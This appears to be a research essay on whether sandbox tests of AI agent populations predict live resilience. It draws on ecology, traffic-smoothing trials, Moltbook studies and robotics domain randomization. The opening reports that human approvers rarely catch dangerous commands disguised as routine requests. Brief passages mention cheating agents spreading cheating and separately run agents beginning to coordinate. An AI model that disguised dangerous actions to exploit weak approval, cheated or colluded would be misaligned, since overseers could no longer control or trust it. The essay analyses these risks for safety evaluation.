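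People who approve AI agents' actions may miss most of the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a controlled Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, people caught a dangerous command disguised as a routine request only 13.6% of the time. After 50 or more earlier requests, they caught it about 5% of the time.

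The effect of a low catch rate depends on what happens after a catch. In the earlier epidemic example, each cheating agent leads 2.4 others to cheat. If people block 13.6% of the cheats before other agents see them, that number falls only to about 2.1, and the cheating still spreads. But if a single catch stops the whole population, and catches are independent, a 13.6% catch rate gives a 95% chance of stopping it within 20 dangerous actions, and even a 5% catch rate gives a 64% chance. A sandbox therefore has to copy the approver's powers as well as their accuracy.

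Users can also leave. After a false price appears, customers who stop trading limit the damage, but if too many leave at once, trade may not recover even when the price does.

People and automatic checks may also disagree about whether a failure has happened. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants thought that 70.6% of the conversations the automatic check marked as failures were successful. They thought that 33% of those it marked as successes were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Live users might therefore intervene after a sandbox would have recorded a recovery, or see no need to intervene when it would have recorded a failure.

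### First reactions and learned behaviour

An operator can measure people's first reactions before launch. Recruits can play users and approvers while the experimenter introduces a false price. The experimenter then records how long they take to respond, what share of errors they catch and whether they leave. Long sessions can also show how attention declines, as in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands. The operator can use these measurements in the sandbox instead of assuming that approval is instant or customers are patient.

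Other changes appear only after people have used the agents for months. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (periods of work before the agent stops). People apparently moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, though those who keep using a product may differ from those who stop.

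A short test with new users would therefore overestimate how often live users approve each action and underestimate how often they interrupt. An operator can test new and experienced users separately, but the experienced users will have learned from a different deployment. Changes to the software's default settings can also change people's role. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default on several Claude Code plans, so earlier measurements of approval delays may no longer apply to those users.

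Competitors are probably the hardest to study in advance, because people have little reason to search for a weakness until the agents handle real money. An operator can pay testers to look for one, but a few days' pay is a much smaller incentive than the chance to profit from a weakness every day.

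## Cases where small-scale findings were checked at full scale

Ecologists have checked whether results from small experiments hold in a whole lake, and traffic engineers have done the same on a busy highway. Nobody has done quite the same for agent populations, but several groups have studied Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, in enough detail to compare it with sandbox results.

### From laboratory populations to a lake

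In the two-option model, the recovery rate falls to zero as the conformity strength β approaches 1. Ecologists expect many living systems to recover more slowly like this before they collapse, and call this critical slowing down. In 2012 two teams reported seeing it in the laboratory.

Veraart and colleagues, in *Recovery Rates Reflect Distance to a Tipping Point in a Living System*, grew cyanobacteria (microbes that live by photosynthesis) under light strong enough to harm them. In a dense population the cells shade each other, but above a critical light level this protection fails and the population collapses. The researchers repeatedly disturbed the population slightly and found that it recovered more slowly as the light approached the critical level. They suggested that recovery rates could help rank systems from resilient to fragile, but said that chance fluctuations made the timing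 of a collapse unpredictable.

Dai and colleagues grew many separate populations of yeast and each day moved a small fraction of each population into fresh food. Yeast cells digest table sugar outside the cell and lose most of the product to their neighbours, so a sparse population can't feed itself. The smaller the fraction moved, the closer the population came to collapse and the more vulnerable it was to a further shock. Its density also fluctuated more widely, and the fluctuations lasted longer.

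The full-scale test had come first, in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Carpenter, the lead author of *From Metaphor to Measurement*, and other ecologists gradually added largemouth bass to a small lake over three years, expecting these predators to take over a food web that smaller fish had dominated. They also monitored a neighbouring lake where they added nothing. Warning signs appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

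The lake researchers did not time the recovery from a series of deliberate shocks, as Veraart and colleagues had. They looked for changes in the lake's ordinary fluctuations, such as rising variance. The two kinds of evidence are connected, because chance displacements last longer when recovery is slow. At a recovery rate of λ, successive measurements one unit of time apart have a correlation of e^(−λ), and the variance is proportional to 1/λ, as with the chance leans in the two-option model. For that model the figures are:

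| Conformity strength (β) | Recovery rate (λ) | Correlation between successive measurements | Variance, relative to β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4 |

An operator could calculate both indicators from live logs without disturbing the system. About 100 successive measurements in each condition would be just enough to tell a correlation of 0.82 from one of 0.95. Variance is less reliable than correlation because it also rises when the random events get bigger. A week of unusually heavy traffic could double the variance without changing the recovery rate. The neighbouring lake helped with this problem because both lakes had the same weather. But the experiment had only one altered lake and one reference lake, so it can't show how often these indicators would give false alarms.

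In both the lake and the laboratory, systems near a tipping point recovered more slowly and fluctuated more. Nobody used the recovery rate of yeast to predict that of a lake, and it would have made little sense to try. The shared result supports the theory behind all three experiments, but it does not show that a number measured in a flask applies at full scale.

In a later experiment, *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings*, Pace and colleagues (2017) fertilised a lake until its indicators passed preset limits, and then stopped. The growing algal bloom subsided, while a large bloom developed in another lake that they kept fertilising. The warning came early enough for an operator to act on, at least in this one case.

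### Can a bottle stand in for a lake?

In *Microcosm Experiments Have Limited Relevance for Community and Ecosystem Ecology* (1996), Carpenter argued that small containers and short experiments exclude or distort processes that matter in whole ecosystems. For example, a tank has no room for large roaming animals, and a few weeks is too short to observe slow changes. He warned that such experiments could become irrelevant, and even a distraction, unless ecologists combined them with field studies at the right scale.

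In an older dispute about lake pollution, some bottle experiments showed algae growing when researchers added carbon, which suggested that keeping phosphorus out of lakes might not prevent blooms. Schindler and colleagues then fertilised a whole Canadian lake with phosphorus and nitrogen but no carbon. The lake still turned green, because it drew carbon dioxide from the air. The bottles had cut the algae off from that supply. A sandbox without web access could mislead in the same way if live agents would look up the correct price online.

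Carpenter's article was part of a special feature on whether ecologists can "bottle nature", and other contributors defended small-scale experiments. Lawton, who ran experiments in climate-controlled chambers called the Ecotron, saw them as a middle step between mathematical models and the complexity of the field. In *Microcosm Experiments Can Inform Global Ecological Problems* (2007), Benton and colleagues pointed out that small experiments are fast and that researchers can control and repeat them, which is rarely possible with an ecosystem and never with the planet.

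These replies are convincing for experiments that test a theory. The yeast populations were good evidence for critical slowing down because Dai and colleagues could run so many of them. The replies are less convincing when the aim is to forecast one particular lake. A sandbox estimate of live resilience is that kind of forecast, so I think Carpenter's objection applies to it almost in full.

### One automated car on a ring

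Traffic engineers ran a small experiment before a large one. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared in every experiment, although the track had no junctions or obstacles. The researchers let the waves continue for at least 45 seconds, then changed how one car drove.

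The automated car tried to hold the average speed of the traffic and slowed down only when it got too close to the car in front. It covered the same distance as before with much less braking and accelerating, which gave the drivers behind it a steadier car to follow. In the first experiment, the variation in speed fell by 80.8%, fuel use by 42.5% and braking events by 98.6%, while the flow of traffic rose by 14.1%. The waves also subsided in another experiment when a trained person drove the car at a steady speed, so the benefit evidently came from the style of driving rather than from automation itself.

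The ring left out lane changes, slip roads and lorries. Stern and colleagues used one car in about twenty to represent a small share of automated cars on a long highway. They noted that on a real road, a large gap might tempt other drivers to change lanes.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The highway test took place near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022, during the morning rush hour. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describes it as building on the closed-track result. The 100 controlled cars made up roughly 2% of local traffic, according to the project summary *CIRCLES*. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that almost 300 cameras on roadside poles tracked the vehicles.

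The engineers also changed the controller. On the ring, one car reacted to the car in front, with some help from an observer who suggested a speed. On the highway, a central program used live traffic data to send target speeds to the whole fleet over the mobile network, and software in each car then adjusted its cruise control. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes this two-layer design. The highway test therefore checked the general idea rather than repeating the ring experiment at a larger scale.

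*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports the clearest result for a single car with its own local controller, driving in one of four lanes. The car reduced the variance of traffic speeds by about 50% up to 600 metres behind it. The ring figure of 80.8% is a reduction in standard deviation. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so the equivalent reduction in variance on the ring was about 96% (1 − 0.192²).

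| | Ring | Interstate 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled cars | 1 of 21 or 22 | 100, about 2% of local traffic |
| Lanes | 1 | 4 |
| Drop in speed variance | About 96%, around the whole ring | About 50%, up to 600 m behind one car |
| Fuel saving | 42.5%, measured in each car | At least 10% expected beforehand |

The effect on the highway was in the same direction as on the ring, but smaller. Part of the reason may be that the ring is closed, so once the automated car has removed a wave, only the same twenty drivers can start another. On a highway, new waves keep arriving from the traffic ahead, and drivers can leave the smoothed lane or cut into it. The engineers seem to have expected a smaller effect, since Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page mentions possible energy savings of 10% or more in real traffic, well below the ring's 42.5%.

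Even the figure of 50% is hard to interpret, because a highway experiment has no proper control group. On the ring, the researchers compared the same drivers before and after one car changed its behaviour. They could not repeat Tuesday's rush hour on Interstate 24 without the controlled cars, and another morning would have had different traffic, weather and accidents. Comparing the traffic behind a controlled car with the traffic ahead of it avoids that problem, but waves grow or fade as they travel backwards even when nobody intervenes. Also, with 100 controlled cars, the traffic ahead of one may already have been affected by another.

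Fuel use is less certain still. Every car on the ring carried a device that recorded its fuel consumption, but the highway researchers could track other people's cars only from outside, so they used models to estimate fuel use from each car's movements. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) says that the project's energy results rely heavily on the accuracy of these models.

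### Cruise control that amplifies disturbances

The calming effect seen on the ring does not extend to automated cars in general. Many cars already on sale have adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models. They recorded over 1,200 miles of one car following another and fitted a mathematical model to each system. All seven systems amplified disturbances, meaning that when the leading car changed speed, the car behind it changed speed by more.

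A small amplification matters because it compounds from one car to the next. If every car responds with 95% of the speed change it sees ahead, a disturbance shrinks to 36% of its original size after 20 cars (0.95²⁰), but at 105% it grows to 265%. An observer watching a single pair of cars could easily miss the difference between a 95% and a 105% response.

Gunter and colleagues then checked their conclusion with a line of identical cars. A disturbance of 6 miles per hour at the front grew to 25 miles per hour, at which point the last car's cruise control switched off. I find this the most encouraging traffic result for predicting a large system from a small one. The conclusion from tests on pairs of cars held for a longer line because the researchers had measured how each car responds to its neighbour, and little else affected how the line behaved. The same approach might work for agents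 that pass work along a chain, provided each agent receives input only from the one before it.

### Three agents in a closed conversation

The sandbox result closest to these cases comes from Kong, Lai and colleagues, in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, first released in May 2026. They let groups of three language-model agents talk for 1,000 rounds without a task, with three runs for each of five models. The agents kept adding new words, but the meaning of what they said soon stopped moving away from where it had started.

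To measure how far the discussion moved from its opening, the researchers turned each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. On average, the last 500 rounds were only 0.192 from the first ten. When agents and Reddit users discussed the same six questions, the average distance from the opening was 0.367 for the agents and 0.507 for the people.

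Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to restore diversity, including other prompts, mixed models and extra training that rewarded variety. None worked reliably. The same early movement and levelling off appeared when a single agent talked to itself, so interaction between agents may have little to do with the effect. They also used each model's first 50 rounds to predict where it would settle. The average error was 0.060, about as large as the variation between runs, so the early rounds were a weak predictor.

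Three runs of 200 rounds also tested resilience by adding unrelated passages to the agents' prompts every 30 rounds. Each shock briefly shifted the conversation, which then returned to its narrow range. Outside the shocks, the average distance from the opening was 0.203, close to the figure for the long undisturbed runs.

However, the passages never entered the agents' long-term memory, so the shock could last only through the agents' own reactions. A false price that disappeared from every prompt after a moment would also do little lasting damage. To measure how strongly the agents are pulled towards the narrow range, an experimenter would have to write the passages into their memory and see whether they still returned to it.

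### Diversity on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. Its AI agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, much as people do on Reddit. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) mapped who replied to whom. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate automatic posts from those that people had prompted. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the agents behave socially at all. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the platform for eight months.

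| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Ji | Snapshot on 2 February | Not stated | Not stated | 17,417, with 161,320 links |
| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | 55,932 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 120,811 who posted |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January to 6 October | 4,189,979 | 19.6 million | 184,909 |

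*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) is the study most directly relevant to semantic collapse. At first sight, the population it describes did the opposite of what the sandbox agents did. Li, Li and Zhou found that the average meaning of a day's posts settled soon after launch and then hardly changed, but individual posts remained very different from one another and new phrases kept replacing old ones. Agents also adapted little to feedback or to the agents they dealt with.

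Much of the contrast may come from the measures. Suppose posts come independently from a stable mix of topics, and two random posts have an average similarity of s. If each day has N posts, the similarity between the averages of two days is about

s / [s + (1 − s)/N].

With s = 0.1, the posts are very diverse, and the averages of two batches of 30 posts have a similarity of 0.77, or a distance of 0.23. If each batch instead has 10,000 equally diverse posts, roughly Moltbook's recent daily volume, the distance falls below 0.001 because of batch size alone.

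The main sandbox measure also compares batches, each containing what three agents said in ten rounds. By that measure, Moltbook after its first days would look even more collapsed than the sandbox. A fairer test would compare individual pieces of text. Kong and colleagues also did this in their Reddit comparison, where the average distance between short passages was 0.377 for agents and 0.653 for people. But Li and colleagues used a different embedding model, so their Moltbook figures aren't directly comparable with these.

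Conversations on Moltbook are also much shorter than those in the sandbox. Kong and colleagues suspect that meaning narrows in the sandbox because models keep reading and repeating earlier output over hundreds of rounds, a process that barely has time to start on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. Even in discussions with at least 25 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that the longest chain was typically three replies deep. Moltbook's diversity therefore doesn't refute the sandbox result, because it comes from conditions that the sandbox did not cover.

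A more hopeful sandbox result also failed to carry over to Moltbook. In a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues, 25 agents in a virtual town formed relationships and organised events. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the difference to design, since the simulated agents had goals, memories and a social setting that encouraged such behaviour. They say that Moltbook agents keep no memory between sessions, whereas Li and colleagues list memory as one of the platform's features. Whether an agent has memory may depend on how its owner sets it up. No one fixed which models the agents run on either, so a researcher rebuilding the population in a sandbox would have to guess which to use.

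The finding that agents adapt little has exceptions. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents shifted their content towards what attracted upvotes. Agents also reacted strongly to changes in the instruction files they download from the platform. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, rate limits and content filters changed behaviour at once, and a redesign of the agents' regular checklist in March halved the daily number of posts. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until it became a step in that checklist. An experimenter who tested Moltbook's resilience with misleading comments might conclude that it was very stable, even though one edited instruction file could change the whole population's behaviour overnight.

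Human involvement is the other obstacle to a clean comparison. Li and colleagues treat Moltbook as a society without human users, but Hou and Ji call it a hybrid of humans and AI. De Marzo and colleagues cite a security investigation that found about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Some of the diversity may therefore come from the owners' instructions, and agents with the same owner may behave alike. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 incident in which agents that were meant to run separately began to coordinate, so even separate agents may not stay independent.

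### What Moltbook's shutdown revealed

Moltbook also experienced a real shock at the end of January, when it went offline after researchers discovered that its database was open to anyone. It returned on 3 February, having cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li used the interruption to test a method for detecting human influence.

Li used the timing of posts to judge whether agents were acting on their own. Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a program that activates them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post regularly. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li took a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a ratio above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it. By this standard, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents were autonomous and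 54.8% were under human influence, with the rest in between. None of the six viral topics that Li traced, such as agents' claims to be conscious, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Li inferred from the restart that agents under human influence came back first. Among agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, though Li elsewhere gives the overall share as 54.8%. Li also reports that autonomous agents resumed posting before their owners re-engaged, and that their share rose from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. These two accounts of who returned first can't both be right. Li also gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, but the reported start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

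The outage could have produced the main result by itself. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, 20 times before a 44-hour outage and 20 times after it. Its 39 gaps have an average of 5.0 hours and a standard deviation of 6.3, a ratio of about 1.26. This perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced only because it posted both before and after the outage. Unless the calculation leaves out the outage, agents that were active on both sides of it will tend to look irregular, whoever controlled them.

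The evidence on how the population changed depends less on this classification. Li compared posts from before the shutdown with those from the first days after it and found that promotional content rose from 20.1% to 28.0%. Casual social posts fell by 59.8%, while technical posts rose by 33.4%. Posting resumed, but the earlier mix of topics did not return. Whether Moltbook recovered therefore depends on whether recovery is measured by activity or by content.

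It is also unclear how much of this change the shutdown caused. The platform was a few days old and still in its launch boom, and De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of weekly active agents later fell from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that. As on Interstate 24, there was no control for comparison. Every agent also needed its owner to reconnect it, so the speed of the return depended largely on how soon thousands of owners noticed the outage and cared enough to log in, which a sandbox containing only agents could not have measured.

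## Varying the sandbox at random

Live conditions are hard to copy in a sandbox. Approvers take longer on busy days, owners rewrite their agents' prompts, and nobody knows exactly which models a live population will run on next month. An experimenter can instead test the population under many possible conditions. Roboticists do this with domain randomization, in which they run many simulations with randomly varied settings, such as friction or lighting, and hope that real conditions will fall within the range.

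### A robot hand trained in simulation

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate objects, using only simulated images with unrealistic random textures. The network could then locate real objects to within 1.5 cm. They argued that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation".

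OpenAI then used the method to teach a robot hand to rotate a block. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports how many rotations the hand completed before it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached the limit of 50. The researchers trained five policies, each with different kinds of variation, and ran each one ten times on the real hand.

| Variation during training | Median rotations on the real hand |
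|---|---|
| Everything | 13 |
| Everything except sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Everything except physical properties | 2 |
| Everything except effects missing from the basic simulator | 2 |
| None | 0 |

Results varied a lot between trials, but the policy trained without randomization never managed more than 6 rotations, while the one trained with full randomization exceeded 6 in six of its ten trials. But learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience with full randomization, compared with about three years without it.

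Policies without memory also did worse, with a median of only 3 or 3.5 rotations. In 80% of cases, the policy's memory after five seconds with a simulated block indicated whether the block was larger or smaller than average, so the policy was apparently adapting to whichever simulation it was in.

The method is now routine. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a robot simulator with randomization built in, calls it critical for transfer. The simulator can also adjust the difficulty automatically as the robot improves. The robot hand in *DeXtreme* (2022), trained with this kind of adjustment, once completed 112 rotations in a row.

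### What theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved limits on how badly a policy trained this way can do in the real world. They treat the simulator as a set of M possible environments, one of which is the real one. The gap is the score of the best possible policy for the real environment minus the score of the policy that does best on average across the set. For a task of H steps, the gap is at most of the order of

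D√(M³H log(MH)).

D is the diameter, an upper limit on the average number of steps the best route takes between any two states. The gap can be at most H, so if it grows roughly as √H, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer. A policy can achieve this by using its early experience to work out which environment it is in, and that requires memory.

Many settings can take any value in a range. *M3imic* (2026), for example, varies the friction under a walking robot between 0.1 and 1.6. For such settings, the guarantee also requires that randomization has some chance of producing an environment close to the real one, and that performance changes smoothly near the real environment. The main term of the bound is inversely proportional to that chance. A wider range is therefore more likely to include the real value, but it can also weaken the guarantee. Doubling the range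 of six independent settings divides the chance by 64 and makes the bound at least 64 times looser.

The condition on D assumes that the system can recover from every state, but a resilience test is meant to check whether a population can recover at all. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to H. The theorem also limits the losses of a trained policy, not the error in a recovery rate measured in a sandbox.

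### Narrowing the range with real data

Experimenters often choose the randomisation ranges by hand, and the choice affects how well policies transfer. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for reality. Tuning the ranges using scores from the second simulator raised performance there by an average of 102% on one task and 80% on another.

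Existing records can also narrow the ranges, without any new trials. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that fits a normal distribution of settings, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to recorded data. Each record i consists of a state s_i, an action a_i and the next state s′_i. The method chooses the μ and Σ that maximise

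Σ_i log E[P_ξ(s′_i | s_i, a_i)],

where P_ξ is the probability of that next state in a simulator with settings ξ, and E averages over settings drawn from the distribution. In other words, it finds the distribution under which the simulator would have been most likely to produce the records. With enough data, the distribution shrinks to the true settings, provided the simulator can reproduce the real system and no other distribution fits equally well.

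Both provisos matter for agent populations. If a setting only matters after a shock, logs from quiet periods may fit many values of it, and more such logs won't narrow them down. Even if no settings reproduce the live system, the method returns the best fit it can find, so a narrow range doesn't prove that the sandbox is right. The guarantee also assumes that the system stays the same while it produces the data, so an operator should leave out logs from before the last change of model version.

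Measuring a setting can be much more useful than randomizing it. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained policies to control a pendulum whose mass and length were hidden, with scores closer to zero being better. Policies trained on wrong default values scored −771, and those trained on a wide range that included the true values scored −749, which was hardly better. Using ten runs on the target system to estimate the mass and length raised the score to −344. Randomizing around those estimates then made the policies worse.

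The "real" pendulum was another simulation with the same equations, so measurement could in principle remove every difference between the two. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to help more when the simulator leaves something out. They recommend measuring what one can and randomizing the rest.

### Designs that look better than they are

Testing too few settings can also mislead experimenters. Suppose an operator compares 20 designs for an agent population. Each recovers in 70% of all possible settings, but in a different, unrelated 70%. The operator tests them all in the same randomly chosen settings and picks the design that recovers most often.

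| Settings tested | Average score of the winning design | Its true recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 70% |
| 100 | 78% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 70% |

The winner looks better than it is because the operator selected it partly for its luck. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. If J(θ, ξ) is the score of design θ in setting ξ, and Ĵ_n(θ) is its average score over n random settings, the bias is

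b = E[max_θ Ĵ_n(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)].

The bias is never negative. In any sample, the winning score is at least as high as the truly best design's score. Over all possible samples, the truly best design's score averages out to its true score, so the average winning score can't be lower than that true score. Muratore and colleagues also show that the bias shrinks or stays the same as n increases.

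They illustrate the bias with a person about to be launched from a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who wants to fly as low as possible. The person can adjust the spring but doesn't know which planet it is. Even after the spring is tuned on 30 simulated draws of the planet, the flight looks about 0.9 metres lower than the best average the person can really achieve.

In the experiments with real machines, policies trained on a single standard simulation failed to balance a ball on a plate in all but two trials and failed to balance a pole in every trial, though they had solved both tasks in simulation. Policies trained with randomization mostly transferred to the real machines.

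An operator can remove the bias from the winner's score by testing the winning design again in settings that were not used to choose it. This corrects only for luck within the range, and does not help if the live deployment lies outside it.

### Randomizing an agent population

Agent populations can be extremely sensitive to settings that look trivial. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and described the same strategic character to them in different formats. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with one format and 23.0% with another.

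The same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27 percentage points when it played against simple programs with fixed strategies. Playing against another agent also amplified the effect for Claude and Gemini models, but reduced it for a DeepSeek model. An experimenter therefore can't work out how sensitive a population is to such a change by testing agents one at a time, or by testing only one model.

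Some details of a sandbox matter more than others. In a simulated epidemic, *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) found no statistically detectable effect of the agents' names. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) altered tool-use tasks in 22 ways based on documented failures. Across 21 models, typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, misleading information about tools by about 40, and error messages from tools by about 30.

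To randomize a sandbox, an experimenter first fixes the condition, the shock and the time limit, then chooses a range for everything else that might affect recovery. The ranges below are examples.

| Setting | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 100 to 5,000 | Growth plans |
| Model mix | Any proportions of the three models in use | Live logs |
| Share of agents on the new version | 0 to 100% | An upgrade may pass through every value |
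| Chance that two agents deal again (δ) | 0.4 to 0.95 | Records of repeat business |
| Approval delay | 0 to 10 minutes | Live logs |
| Human share of participants | 0 to 50% | Account records |

An earlier position paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), has a longer checklist that includes memory, the network of contacts and the order of instructions. Since no study can vary everything, the team recommends starting with whatever could plausibly produce the claimed result, trying several values of each setting, and using more than one family of models.

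The next step is to draw combinations of settings at random. Six settings with five values each give 15,625 combinations, which is usually too many to test. But if the population fails in 5% of the range, 59 random combinations have a 95% chance of including at least one from that 5% (1 − 0.95⁵⁹), however many settings vary. Recovery also involves chance, so each combination needs several runs.

Within each combination, the experimenter then applies the same shock to every design at the same moment and pairs each disturbed run with an undisturbed control. Muratore and colleagues similarly gave competing policies the same starting positions and sensor noise. If two designs' results have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, comparing the designs therefore takes one-fifth as many runs as it would without matching.

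Finally, the experimenter reports how recovery varies across the range, where it is worst and which settings matter most. These invented results give the share of runs that recover from a false price within four hours:

| Agents on the new version | No approval delay | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 4% |

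Recovery averages 90%, but the population collapses when most agents run the new version and approval takes ten minutes. Changing one setting at a time from the top left would not reveal this, because a longer delay alone lowers recovery only to 97% and the new version alone doesn't lower it.

The earlier model of delayed approval shows how this could happen. Suppose agents on the old version correct errors with a strength of 0.05 per minute, and agents on the new version with a strength of 0.2 per minute. When 90% run the new version, the average strength is 0.185. Multiplying this by a ten-minute delay gives 1.85, which is above 1.57, the threshold beyond which each correction overshoots by more than the last. When half run the new version, the product is 1.25 and the price still settles.

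The experimenter should also rerun the worst-scoring combinations of settings before reporting them, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low. Lists of the most important settings can be unreliable too. In their May paper, Ye and colleagues found that the number of recommended posts affected how much GPT-5.2 agents clustered by opinion, while how often agents were active had no significant effect. The October paper found the reverse for the same model. Changes in the set-up or the statistical tests may explain the difference.

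### Training a policy and estimating a property

Roboticists mostly use randomization to train a policy that works whatever the real settings are, so they don't have to know those settings. An experimenter who wants to predict live resilience does have to know them, because resilience depends on them. In the invented example, 90% would be the right forecast only if the live population spent equal time in all twelve conditions. If the operator completes the upgrade and approval takes ten minutes, the right forecast is close to 4%.

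Results from robotics are evidence against treating a randomized average as a prediction. OpenAI's fully randomized policy had a median of 50 rotations in simulation and 13 on the real hand. In the SIMPLER study, averaging over randomly altered scenes ranked policies less accurately than matching the simulation to the real scene did.

A randomized sandbox is more useful for finding limits on recovery. If the operator knows that approval never takes more than three minutes, recovery in the table is between 96% and 99%, whatever the mix of versions. The operator can reach a verdict from that range without an exact forecast, as long as the sandbox has no other important differences from the live deployment. Randomization can also help an operator find a design that recovers across the whole range of conditions, which was its original purpose.

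### Mechanisms that nobody thought to include

Randomizing the known settings does not reveal a mechanism that the sandbox lacks. OpenAI's researchers tried a ball instead of a block, and the robot hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest this may be because they had not varied any settings related to rolling. The block's edges also sometimes caught in a screw hole the simulator did not include.

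A partial remedy is to add general disturbances that can stand in for unknown ones. In the OpenAI experiment, adding rough versions of effects missing from the basic simulator raised the median number of rotations from 2 to 13. *M3imic* pushes its simulated robot at random. In an agent population, the experimenter could randomly drop messages, delay tools and replace a few agents' choices.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether training with some disturbances helps with others. They trained a small model on typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but never on error messages. Error messages reduced its accuracy by 23 percentage points, compared with 32 for a model trained on unaltered tasks. The training therefore removed only about a quarter of the loss, apparently by making the model more likely to retry. This result also concerns single agents, not populations. The survey *Physical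 AI* (2026) concludes that researchers still have to test transfer directly in the real world. For agent populations, this means correcting sandbox estimates with live measurements.

### Settings that change together

On a busy day, agents have more work, approvers take longer and tools respond slowly. If the experimenter draws these three settings independently, all three fall in their worst 10% in one combination in 1,000, and a sample of 59 combinations has a 6% chance of including such a case. If busy days cause all three, the live population may face all three at their worst 10% of the time. Independent draws also produce conditions that never occur in live use, such as long queues with no work.

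The experimenter can avoid both problems by drawing whole hours from the live logs and copying each hour's load, delays and tool speeds together. Logs contain only combinations that have already occurred, so it makes sense to add some extreme ones. If the logs are too short, the experimenter can use the method that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, which includes a covariance that can represent settings that rise and fall together. Vuong and colleagues also suggest modelling such relationships, although they varied each setting independently.

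### Ranges so wide that everything fails

If approval delays range up to a full day, any design that depends on approval will probably fail at some delay in that range, so a report of the worst case will show them all failing. The operator can often narrow the range by measuring the delay, as Rizvi and Tomar recommend. When that isn't possible, the designs may still differ in how much of the range they can handle. A design that fails only when approval takes more than six hours is better than one that fails after ten minutes.

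An operator can also respond to a failure under some conditions by restricting use under those conditions. Ye and colleagues distinguish sensitivity to real conditions, which limits where a claim holds, from sensitivity to arbitrary details of the simulation, which suggests that the result is an artefact. In the invented example, the operator could launch the new version with a rule that pauses the agents' corrections whenever approval takes longer than three minutes.

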